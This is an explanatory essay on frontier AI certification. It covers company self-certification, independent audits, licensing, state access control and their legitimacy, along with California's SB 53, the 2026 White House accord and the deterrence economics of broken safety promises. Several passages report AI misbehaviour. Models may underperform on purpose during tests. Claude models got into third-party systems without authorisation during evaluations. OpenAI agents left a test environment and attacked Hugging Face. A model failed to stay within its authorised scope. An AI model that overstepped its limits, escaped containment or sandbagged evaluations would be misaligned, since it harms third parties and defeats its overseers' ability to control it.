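# Who certifies frontier AI? Self-certification, audits, licences and state control of access

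## What is a trust model for frontier AI, and what would make one legitimate?

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build them, and people use them for anything from writing software to asking medical questions. The same models may help an attacker break into a computer network, so somebody has to judge whether a model is safe enough before it goes on sale. A trust model is an arrangement that determines who sets the standard for a system, who checks the system and who can stop its release. A company can vouch for its own model or hire an auditor, and a state can require a licence or decide who may use the model.

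In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*, developers may give the government a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and a separate clause rules out any mandatory licence. Under the text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, determines which models qualify.

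### Where the frontier lies

Researchers define frontier AI in different ways. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Their examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. They chose the word "could" because much of what they propose has to happen before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They conceded that the definition was too loose to put into a law.

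*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the state of the art. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) requires capabilities at or slightly beyond the current cutting edge. All of these definitions leave out narrow systems, however harmful, such as a model that only searches for toxic molecules. Lawmakers often prefer to count computing power, which is easier to administer. But the usual count covers only the first phase of training, and Brundage and colleagues point out that developers now get a growing share of performance from later training and from extra computation while the model runs.

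Executive Order 14409 uses a narrower category, the "covered frontier model", for models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that officials set through a classified process. A model could be extremely good at biology and still fall outside this category.

### Why outsiders cannot verify a safety claim

The developer holds the evidence, including test results, training records and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. Some outside testers get access, but Brundage and colleagues say they work under bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Readers can seldom tell from what companies choose to publish under what conditions they ran a test or whether they softened a bad result. Buyers are in no better position. Nguyen, in *Assuring Intelligence*, an essay for the Council on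 Foreign Relations, reckons that most organisations buying frontier AI understand less about how the models behave than about the supply chain of their office furniture.

A used-car buyer can reasonably suspect a bad car if the seller will not let a mechanic inspect it. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) applies the same inference to institutions that withhold information. The inference is weaker for AI because some of the secrecy is justified. Developers withhold details of how a model might assist with chemical or biological weapons, since a reader could use them. A careful company and a careless one may therefore look equally secretive from outside, and the careless one can make the same safety claims while spending less on the work needed to support them.

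Even with full access, testers could not prove that a model is safe. If they fail to get it to do something dangerous, they learn only that they could not do so with the tools and time they had. Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and escape notice. A model might also perform badly on purpose during a test, which Brundage and colleagues expect to become more likely as systems improve. Developers keep changing their products, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

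A cheated car buyer bears most of the loss himself, but a frontier model can harm people who never bought it. A hospital whose records an attacker encrypts with a model's help had no say in how carefully anybody tested that model. Economists call such harms to third parties negative externalities. Better-informed customers will not remove them, because a customer may be content with a product that endangers somebody else. The developer also decides when its own system is too risky to ship, even though it wants to ship quickly and hold its market position.

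### Four powers, and who holds them

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation: processes for setting standards, reporting duties that let regulators see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to make developers comply. Trust models are easier to compare using a slightly different division into four powers: setting the standard, checking compliance, stopping a release, and choosing who gets access. Checking and stopping are separate powers because an auditor may find a serious fault but be unable to stop the release. Choosing who gets access is also separate because a model can be available to forty companies and closed to everyone else, which is neither a release nor a ban.

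Self-certification leaves all four with the developer, which tests its own system and declares that it meets a standard, often one it wrote. The standard is usually a frontier safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. According to Narayanan and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's 2023 account of its approach, outside experts attacked the models to find weaknesses, but OpenAI's own team and a board it shared with Microsoft, its business partner, decided whether to deploy them.

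A third-party audit is an assessment by an organisation independent of the developer, though the developer often pays for it. Only the checking passes to the auditor. The developer can still release a model after the auditor reports a grave problem, unless a law, an insurer or a large customer requires a clean report. One way to check the auditor is accreditation, in which a public or recognised body approves the auditor and can withdraw that approval.

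A licence is official permission that a developer must hold before it may develop, release or export a model. A public authority sets the standard and can refuse permission. It can do the checking with its own staff or rely on accredited auditors. Its power to stop a model may extend to models already in use, and Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline for a time in 2026. Licensing can also be de facto, when developers treat a formally voluntary process as compulsory because they expect punishment for refusing. Lawyers raised something close to this within weeks of the June order. The full title of Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications".

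Access control covers any rule or decision by a developer or a state about who may use a model. A trusted partner is an organisation that receives a restricted model before the public does. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the 30 days in the US order as a window for the government to examine a model before trusted partners get it. The government also helps to pick these partners, and A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order contains no criteria for the choice.

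| Trust model | Sets the standard | Checks compliance | Can stop a release | Chooses who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Third-party audit | Developer, standards body or legislature | Auditor | Developer, unless a pass is compulsory | Developer |
| Licence | Public authority | Authority or accredited auditors | Public authority | Developer, within the licence's terms |
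| Access control | Developer or state | Developer or state | Whoever controls access | Developer, state or both |

### The right to decide, and the belief in it

A body can hold one of these powers without being entitled to it. It has normative legitimacy if it has a justified claim to decide for others. It has perceived legitimacy, which Buchanan and Keohane call sociological legitimacy, if the people affected believe it has the right to decide. A body can have one kind without the other, as when most people distrust a competent and fair certifier or support one that has no good claim to its role.

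Belief in a certificate also varies with the audience. Chinese rules require state approval of generative AI models before public release. Nguyen argues that this gives companies a clear path at home but helps them very little abroad, because a European procurement officer cannot justify a purchase with a certificate that her own superiors do not recognise. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues more generally that what counts as legitimate depends partly on the communities that have to accept an institution's authority. For a private AI auditor, those communities include developers, customers and governments, which may want different things from it.

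Legitimacy matters most when somebody disagrees with a decision. Buchanan and Keohane explain this through content-independent reasons, which are reasons to follow a rule whatever one thinks of it. Someone who has agreed to a club's rules has such a reason. A developer told to hold back a model will often believe the model is fine, but if the body giving the order is legitimate, the developer still has a reason to comply. Scharpf (2003) gives a practical reason for legitimacy in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, arguing that a government whose people don't believe it is legitimate either fails to get its way or has to become a police state. He also thinks the need for justification rises with the interests at stake, which suggests that blocking a product takes a better argument than asking a developer to fill in a form.

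Obedience out of fear is little evidence that an institution is legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak state's consent to the World Trade Organization (WTO) can do much to make the WTO legitimate, since staying out would hurt that state so much. The same doubt seems to apply when a company joins a voluntary review because it fears the consequences of declining.

### Participation, procedure and results

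The political scientist Scharpf distinguishes two grounds on which modern democracies claim legitimacy. Input legitimacy, or government by the people, requires that citizens take part and that those who govern respond to their preferences. Output legitimacy, or government for the people, requires that policies solve common problems and that institutions guard against abuse by majorities or self-interested officials. An independent central bank relies heavily on output legitimacy, but Scharpf points out that its independence rests on legislation, and that a legislature could normally reverse the bank's choices or revoke that independence.

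Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, thought this left out what happens between the vote and the outcome. She called the missing part throughput legitimacy. It concerns the quality of the process, meaning whether it runs efficiently, officials answer for their decisions, citizens can get information, and organised groups outside government get a hearing.

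Participation, results and procedure do not compensate for one another equally. Schmidt (2019) argues in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* that good results can make up for weak participation, and strong participation can make up for poor results. Excellent procedure cannot make up for a lack of either, but bad procedure damages both. Her example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal overshadowed its real achievements.

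For AI, this makes procedure very important. Voters have hardly any influence on a technical threshold for cyber capabilities, and results are hard to measure because attacks that never happened can't be counted. Schmidt considers procedure indispensable when political input is remote and outcomes are uncertain for some time, as they are here.

Buchanan and Keohane consider what makes bodies that no electorate chose, such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund, legitimate. They ask that such a body have the continuing consent of democratic states. They also propose three criteria: minimal moral acceptability (the body does not persist in serious injustice), comparative benefit (it provides something that no feasible alternative would provide much better) and integrity (its conduct matches its own procedures and goals). The more of these criteria a body meets, the stronger its claim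 to legitimacy, so one that falls short on a single criterion may still have a claim, especially if the alternative is bad.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a body meets these criteria. So the two authors also require it to justify its controversial decisions in public and to let outsiders challenge even the terms on which it is held accountable. Accountability alone is not enough, because a body may be accountable to the wrong people. The World Bank, for example, was long highly accountable to its largest donors. An auditor who answers mainly to the company paying it has a similar defect.

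Buchanan and Keohane set a lower democratic standard for the WTO because no world electorate exists. The United States has an electorate, a Congress and courts, so there is no obvious reason to ask less of a US national security agency than they ask of the WTO, and some reason to ask more. Their worry that democracies neglect foreigners applies directly to such an agency, since people in other countries also use American models and suffer from their misuse.

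### Five tests

These authors' arguments yield five tests that apply to a company, an auditor or a state, although none of them wrote a checklist for AI.

1. A lawful source of authority. Somebody entitled to do so gave the body its power and can take it back. This comes from Scharpf on independent agencies, and from Buchanan and Keohane on democratic consent. A private auditor has to borrow its authority from a contract, a statute or an accrediting body.
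2. A published rule. Nobody can hold a certifier to a standard they cannot read. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public. The practical worry, in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), is that the government gains some freedom to widen or narrow its review without telling anyone.
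3. Independently checked evidence. People with no stake in the answer examine the facts. That goes for the certifier's record as well as for the developer's, and it is the mechanic's inspection from the used-car market.
4. A chance to contest the decision. The developer needs one, and so do people who would bear the harm. Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and takes objections before it decides.
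5. Good results. The comparison is with the feasible alternatives. Both kinds of error belong in the count: dangerous models that got through, and useful ones that the certifier kept from the public for no good reason.

Minimal moral acceptability stands behind the whole list. A certifier that violated basic rights would not redeem itself by publishing its rules.

### When a secret review works

The tests of legitimacy can conflict. Brundage and colleagues report that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. That is a good result, but in the same paper they describe public reporting on government-led assessments as uncommon and limited, with the UK institute the most open of the bodies involved.

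Suppose a classified review catches a model that would have let amateurs shut down a power grid. The review does well on results, but it does badly on having a published rule and is difficult to contest. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, observes that the June order lets developers discuss with the government whether a model is in scope, but leaves "advanced cyber capabilities" undefined, apparently for the classified process to settle. Developers can therefore argue their case, but they don't know what standard they have to meet.

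Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If testers publish their exact questions, developers can prepare for them, which makes the next test less informative. A detailed account of a weakness may help an attacker. Neither reason requires an agency to hide its general criteria, the number of models it has held back or the existence of an appeal.

A harder problem is that the good result is also secret. If an agency reveals neither its evidence nor its decisions, the public has only the agency's word that it has succeeded, which was the original complaint about the developers. Buchanan and Keohane favour a very strong presumption of openness that good reasons can rebut, because "there can be no democratic response to secret action by bureaucracies" that do not answer to the public. Independent reviewers with security clearance could examine the evidence without publishing it. That would meet the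 third test, and so give some confidence that the fifth is met, but it would still fall short on the second.

### Two kinds of concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Concentration of power occurs when a few actors, private or public, make decisions that bind others, with weak checks. Either can occur without the other, though people often treat them as one problem.

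A market can be concentrated while the power to decide about safety is dispersed. Three companies might sell nearly all frontier AI while a legislature writes the safety standard, independent auditors test against it and a court hears appeals. Conversely, thirty companies might compete fiercely while a single official can block any of their models for undisclosed reasons. A competition authority would find little to object to in the second case, since it usually deals with market share. Scharpf lists the classic remedies for concentrated political power: several separately accountable holders of power, independent courts and veto positions. He also notes that every additional veto makes effective action harder, which is a serious drawback for a regulator facing a model due out within days.

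Each kind can still strengthen the other. Nguyen expects trusted assurance to give market power to the firms that have it, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a small company unable to afford even a basic audit might give up on launching a product. Large firms may also gain influence over the officials who oversee them and steer the regulator towards their own interests. This is called regulatory capture, and it can leave a state formally holding all four powers while a few companies decide how it uses them.

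## When can a company's own certificate be believed?

A company's own certificate is believable when outsiders are likely to catch a false one and the company would lose more from exposure than it gained from the falsehood. Manufacturers themselves certify most of the toys sold in the European Union, and parents can usually believe them, because anybody can buy a toy, test it and expose a false declaration, and the manufacturer would then lose more than it saved. For most of frontier AI's history, models have also come to market through self-certification, on the developer's word alone. But the chance of exposure is low, since the developer holds the evidence, and the legal penalties have so far been small.

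### From framework to system card

Anthropic published the first well-known frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits them to keeping risks below thresholds they define in advance, continuing to check whether their safeguards are adequate, and assigning people and resources to the work. According to the UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough.

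A threshold describes something a model might make possible, for example a person with an ordinary science degree building a biological weapon. Nobody can test this directly, so staff choose substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory work, simulated computer networks for the model to break into, or trials in which novices attempt a harmless task with the model's help. They also choose how much effort to put into the tests. A model often does much better with good software tools and many attempts, so a team that stops early can honestly report a result that is falsely reassuring.

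The company must then interpret the results. Suppose its framework calls for extra safeguards once a model can break into well-defended company networks. Staff test the model on twenty simulated networks, and it gets into six. The company may treat the threshold as crossed. Or it may argue that nobody was defending the simulated networks, so six successes prove little about real ones. Both readings are defensible, but the company can launch on time only if it adopts the second.

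If the company accepts that the model has crossed the threshold, it has to add safeguards. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, watch for suspicious users, or tighten security around the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. A thief who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards. Somebody must then judge whether these measures are enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. Finally, the company publishes the model with a system card, a report that describes the tests, the results and the safeguards. Some run to hundreds of pages, and an expert can learn a lot from one, but she sees only the tests that the company chose to run and report.

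### What California and New York add

Until 2026 an American developer could ignore its own framework without breaking any law written for AI. California changed that with SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law's heaviest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue of more than 500 million dollars in the previous year. The computing total includes fine-tuning and other later training.

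Such a company must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten matters the framework must address, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the dangers of using a model inside the company. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. With each new model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part.

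The developer decides what the framework says. It has to describe its approach to each of the ten matters, but the state sets no minimum level of safety and no official approves the document. A company could comply fully by publishing a threshold so high that no model would ever cross it. Outsiders could at least see that it had done so, which they often could not before. A company can also rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days.

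The strongest provision is probably the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to a million dollars per violation if it makes a prohibited statement, fails to publish a required document or report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to an earlier draft cut the maximum penalty from 10 million dollars, added the good-faith exemption and made risk assessments of internal use confidential. Those assessments now go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

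Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to that office, normally within 15 days, but the term is defined narrowly. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without injuring anyone, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report that its model broke into another company's computers and stole files. OpenAI seems to have noticed this gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported in August 2026 that the company had asked for an amendment requiring developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls.

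New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

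Both statutes leave the developer to set the standard and decide on the release. They also add a public record that an employee, a journalist or a prosecutor can compare with what the company did.

### The price of a broken promise

Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model until certain safeguards work. Breaking the promise would earn it 500 million dollars, because it would reach customers months before a rival. Outsiders have a 10% chance of finding out. If the company keeps its profit even when caught, a fine of 1 billion dollars has an expected cost of only 100 million dollars, so breaking the promise is still profitable. The fine would have to exceed 5 billion dollars to deter the company.

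In general, the promise is worth keeping when *p* × *F* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from breaking the promise. The penalty must therefore be larger than *G* / *p*. The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning for crime in general in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). The numbers here are invented, but they show how much depends on detection.

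| Chance that outsiders detect the breach | Penalty needed to deter a gain of $500 million |
|---|---|
| 100% | more than $500 million |
| 50% | more than $1 billion |
| 10% | more than $5 billion |
| 1% | more than $50 billion |

Confiscating the profit does little to reduce the fine needed. If a court takes the 500 million as well, the company loses *F* + *G* when outsiders catch it, and the fine has to exceed *G* × (1 − *p*) / *p*. At a 10% chance of detection, that is still 4.5 billion dollars.

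SB 53's million-dollar penalty is tiny compared with these figures. At a 10% chance of detection, it deters only breaches worth less than 100,000 dollars. Even if detection were certain, a prosecutor would have to prove more than 500 separate violations to outweigh the gain in the example. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how courts count violations. Under the state's general consumer laws, Californian courts have sometimes counted each customer or each misleading communication as a separate violation.

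A company can lose more than the fine. Large customers may leave, insurers may raise their prices, and good engineers may go to a competitor. A company about to go public has an unusually large amount at stake. For the biggest developers these losses could run to billions, so they may be deterred even though the statutory fine is small. But customers and investors cannot react to a breach they never hear about. Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% cuts the penalty needed for deterrence by four fifths, and is probably easier than raising the fine fivefold. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers may therefore matter more than its penalties, because employees are often the only people outside management who know what happened.

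The formula also assumes that people can recognise a breach when they see it. If a company has promised "appropriate" safeguards, its critics can argue for years about whether it broke the promise, and a larger fine will not settle the matter.

### Chemicals and aircraft

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours that its members had to adopt. The programme had no explicit sanctions for members that adopted the codes and then did little. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical firms, using the emissions that plants report to the US government. Firms that polluted heavily for their size were more likely to be members, and members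 then improved more slowly than non-members.

The likely reason is that a badge is most valuable to a firm with a bad reputation. If joining is easy and nobody expels poor performers, such firms join, and the public cannot tell them from the conscientious members. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, later supported the finding on pollution. It estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme.

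The same two economists, however, found that accidents were markedly rarer at members' plants. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and attracts news coverage, while slow pollution mostly harms other people and is hard to trace. If that explains the difference, companies keep the promises that already serve their interests. A frontier developer would then protect its model weights from theft fairly well, because they are valuable property, but take less care to prevent harm to other people.

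Boeing's 737 MAX went through a much stricter certification process than any AI developer faces in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applied published standards and could refuse to certify the aircraft, but it delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. The aircraft entered service in 2017. Two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

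The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for 737 MAX pilots. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. When Boeing's engineers made MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, more powerful, the company did not tell the FAA officials who were deciding what training pilots needed. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf, 39% of those who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure.

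Boeing is an awkward case for the deterrence formula. When it settled criminal charges in January 2021, its criminal fine of $243.6 million matched what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain deters only a company that is sure of exposure. But the whole affair cost Boeing about $20 billion, and even a 10% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of about eight times the savings. Honesty was clearly the better choice financially, yet the concealment happened anyway. The people involved probably did not think they were taking that risk, because they did not expect the aircraft to crash. A manager who meets a launch date may also have collected a bonus and moved on before shareholders pay for the consequences.

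So a large penalty can fail when the people who decide underestimate the danger. An AI developer is at least as likely to make this mistake as Boeing was, because aircraft engineers had decades of crash data and nobody has anything comparable for frontier models.

### How sixteen companies scored

The best evidence on AI companies' own promises comes from the commitments the Biden administration obtained in 2023. Seven companies signed that July and eight more in September, and The White House (2024) announced in July 2024 that Apple had joined them. The eight commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and reporting capabilities publicly. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues (The White House, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, 2023).

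In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all sixteen companies. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original document. For every company and indicator, they looked for material the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on about three quarters. The whole team settled the rest.

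The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. (One passage of the study gives 22.9%, but the individual companies' scores average 17%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

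A zero means that the scorers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish such evidence. A company might guard its weights well but keep its methods secret because disclosing them could help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they note that at least one company satisfied each of the three security indicators on public evidence alone, so the others could presumably disclose more without helping thieves.

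The scores can also be too generous. The average score for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92%, partly because companies that make no such models got the points automatically. All sixteen companies earned a point for joining a forum on information sharing because they all belonged to the same government-run consortium. Where the wording was vague, the scorers gave credit for any reasonable step. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

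Unlike the evidence on Responsible Care, these scores give no sign that the worst performers rushed to sign up. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten signatories. The first seven companies to sign also scored higher than the eight that followed. But the scores measure openness rather than safety, and large companies can afford more people to write reports.

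The scores also don't show that the commitments changed anything, since many of the companies might have tested their models in the same way without signing. For its November 2024 article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep their promises under President Trump. Only some said explicitly that they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The commitments are weaker if people doubt that they will outlast the administration they were made to.

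Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise with the same indicators. The closest later measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025, which two of the same researchers helped to produce. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop comes from changes to the index's questions and set of companies, but the index gives no evidence that companies became more open.

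### Promises under pressure in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, withdrew that commitment and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

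A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead and the public may be no safer. OpenAI had already reserved the right in April 2025 to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But the new version releases Anthropic from its promise when a rival is close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Customers who had relied on the old policy found that the company could withdraw it without breaking any law, though they did at least learn of the change because Anthropic published it.

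Other evidence against self-certification came from testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into third parties' systems without authorisation during evaluations, and similar disclosures by OpenAI and Meta. In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A system card published at release would not have protected Hugging Face, because the attack happened before any release.

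California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over this on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while it missed or ignored signs that its agents were already escaping. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. No court has yet ruled on these claims. If the allegation is right, OpenAI's assurance was unreliable because the company did not know what its own systems were doing, a problem that fines would do little to fix. The parallel with Boeing is fairly close. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months earlier, while executives pressed for faster testing.

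OpenAI answered that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July. Bonta's case draws on some of the company's own disclosures. This gives developers a reason to hide their failures, because publishing them gives prosecutors evidence. Developers should face worse consequences for hiding failures than for disclosing them, which requires a clear duty to report incidents of this kind.

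Self-certification can stop a release. Reuters, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal testing. This is better evidence of good faith than any system card, because a careless company would be unlikely to give up the income from a finished model.

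It is less clear how far this case generalises. OpenAI was under investigation in California, faced intense public scrutiny after the summer's incidents, and already had a strong model on sale, so holding back the next one meant giving up less and looked more prudent than it might have a year earlier. Nobody outside the industry knows how many other models should also have been held back.

### The White House accord

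On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new set of promises at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the new ones.

Trump posted the document as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, its own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

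The companies agreed to four layers of control. First, they are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them again, though the accord doesn't specify how good that auditor or evaluator must be. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they uncover.

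In some respects the accord improves on the promises of 2023. It covers training as well as release, which matters after the incidents of the summer, and it assigns duties to particular people inside each company. But it contains no thresholds and no test for models to pass. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers obliges the company to publish the findings. The accord therefore falls short of what Wang and colleagues recommended, which was that voluntary commitments be precise and come with evidence the public can verify.

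It has no penalties either. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that the arrangement carries no legal weight and that companies "should" adopt the four layers, although the signatories also declare themselves committed to doing so. Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves open turning the measures into law later. Like the review of new models under Executive Order 14409, the arrangement is formally voluntary.

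A public promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers, so the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that it might punish a signatory that advertises these controls and fails to maintain them. The argument is sound in principle, but it depends on the FTC being willing to bring the case. Duball noticed that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, when he listed the bodies that would deal with bad actors.

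States may be more willing. Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than frontier AI, and treats the company's safety promises as deceptive statements. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up profits from the practices he objects to. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), he also seeks 2,500 dollars per violation, so it would take 200,000 violations to reach the 500 million dollars in the deterrence example. If he wins, the order and the lost profits will probably matter more to other developers than the fines. Developers could also respond by promising less. Vague safety statements are harder to challenge as deceptive, so this kind of enforcement also needs a law like SB 53, which requires companies to put their promises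 in writing.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the signatories to agree on dates. According to the White House's account, carried by CNA (2026), each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its controls. The companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

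These dates let outsiders check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year. They will find it much harder to learn what standards the auditor is using, because the minimum standards are internal and are not due until a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor.

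## Do independent auditors solve the problem?

Independent auditors solve part of the problem. They can see evidence that a developer keeps from the public, so they raise the chance that somebody catches a false safety claim. But the developer usually chooses them, pays them and decides what they may see, and auditors in that position have a poor record in other industries. The companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire independent auditors by the end of 2026.

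### What an auditor would examine

Brundage and colleagues, whose January 2026 paper sets out a detailed plan for independent audits, think that auditing only the model on sale is too narrow. A frontier developer runs many systems, including research models, early versions for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled and miss a more dangerous system elsewhere in the company. OpenAI's agents were in a test environment when they set out to attack Hugging Face, so an audit of the company's public products would have revealed little about them.

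The plan therefore covers the whole company. Auditors would test the models together with their safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. They would also check who can access the model weights.

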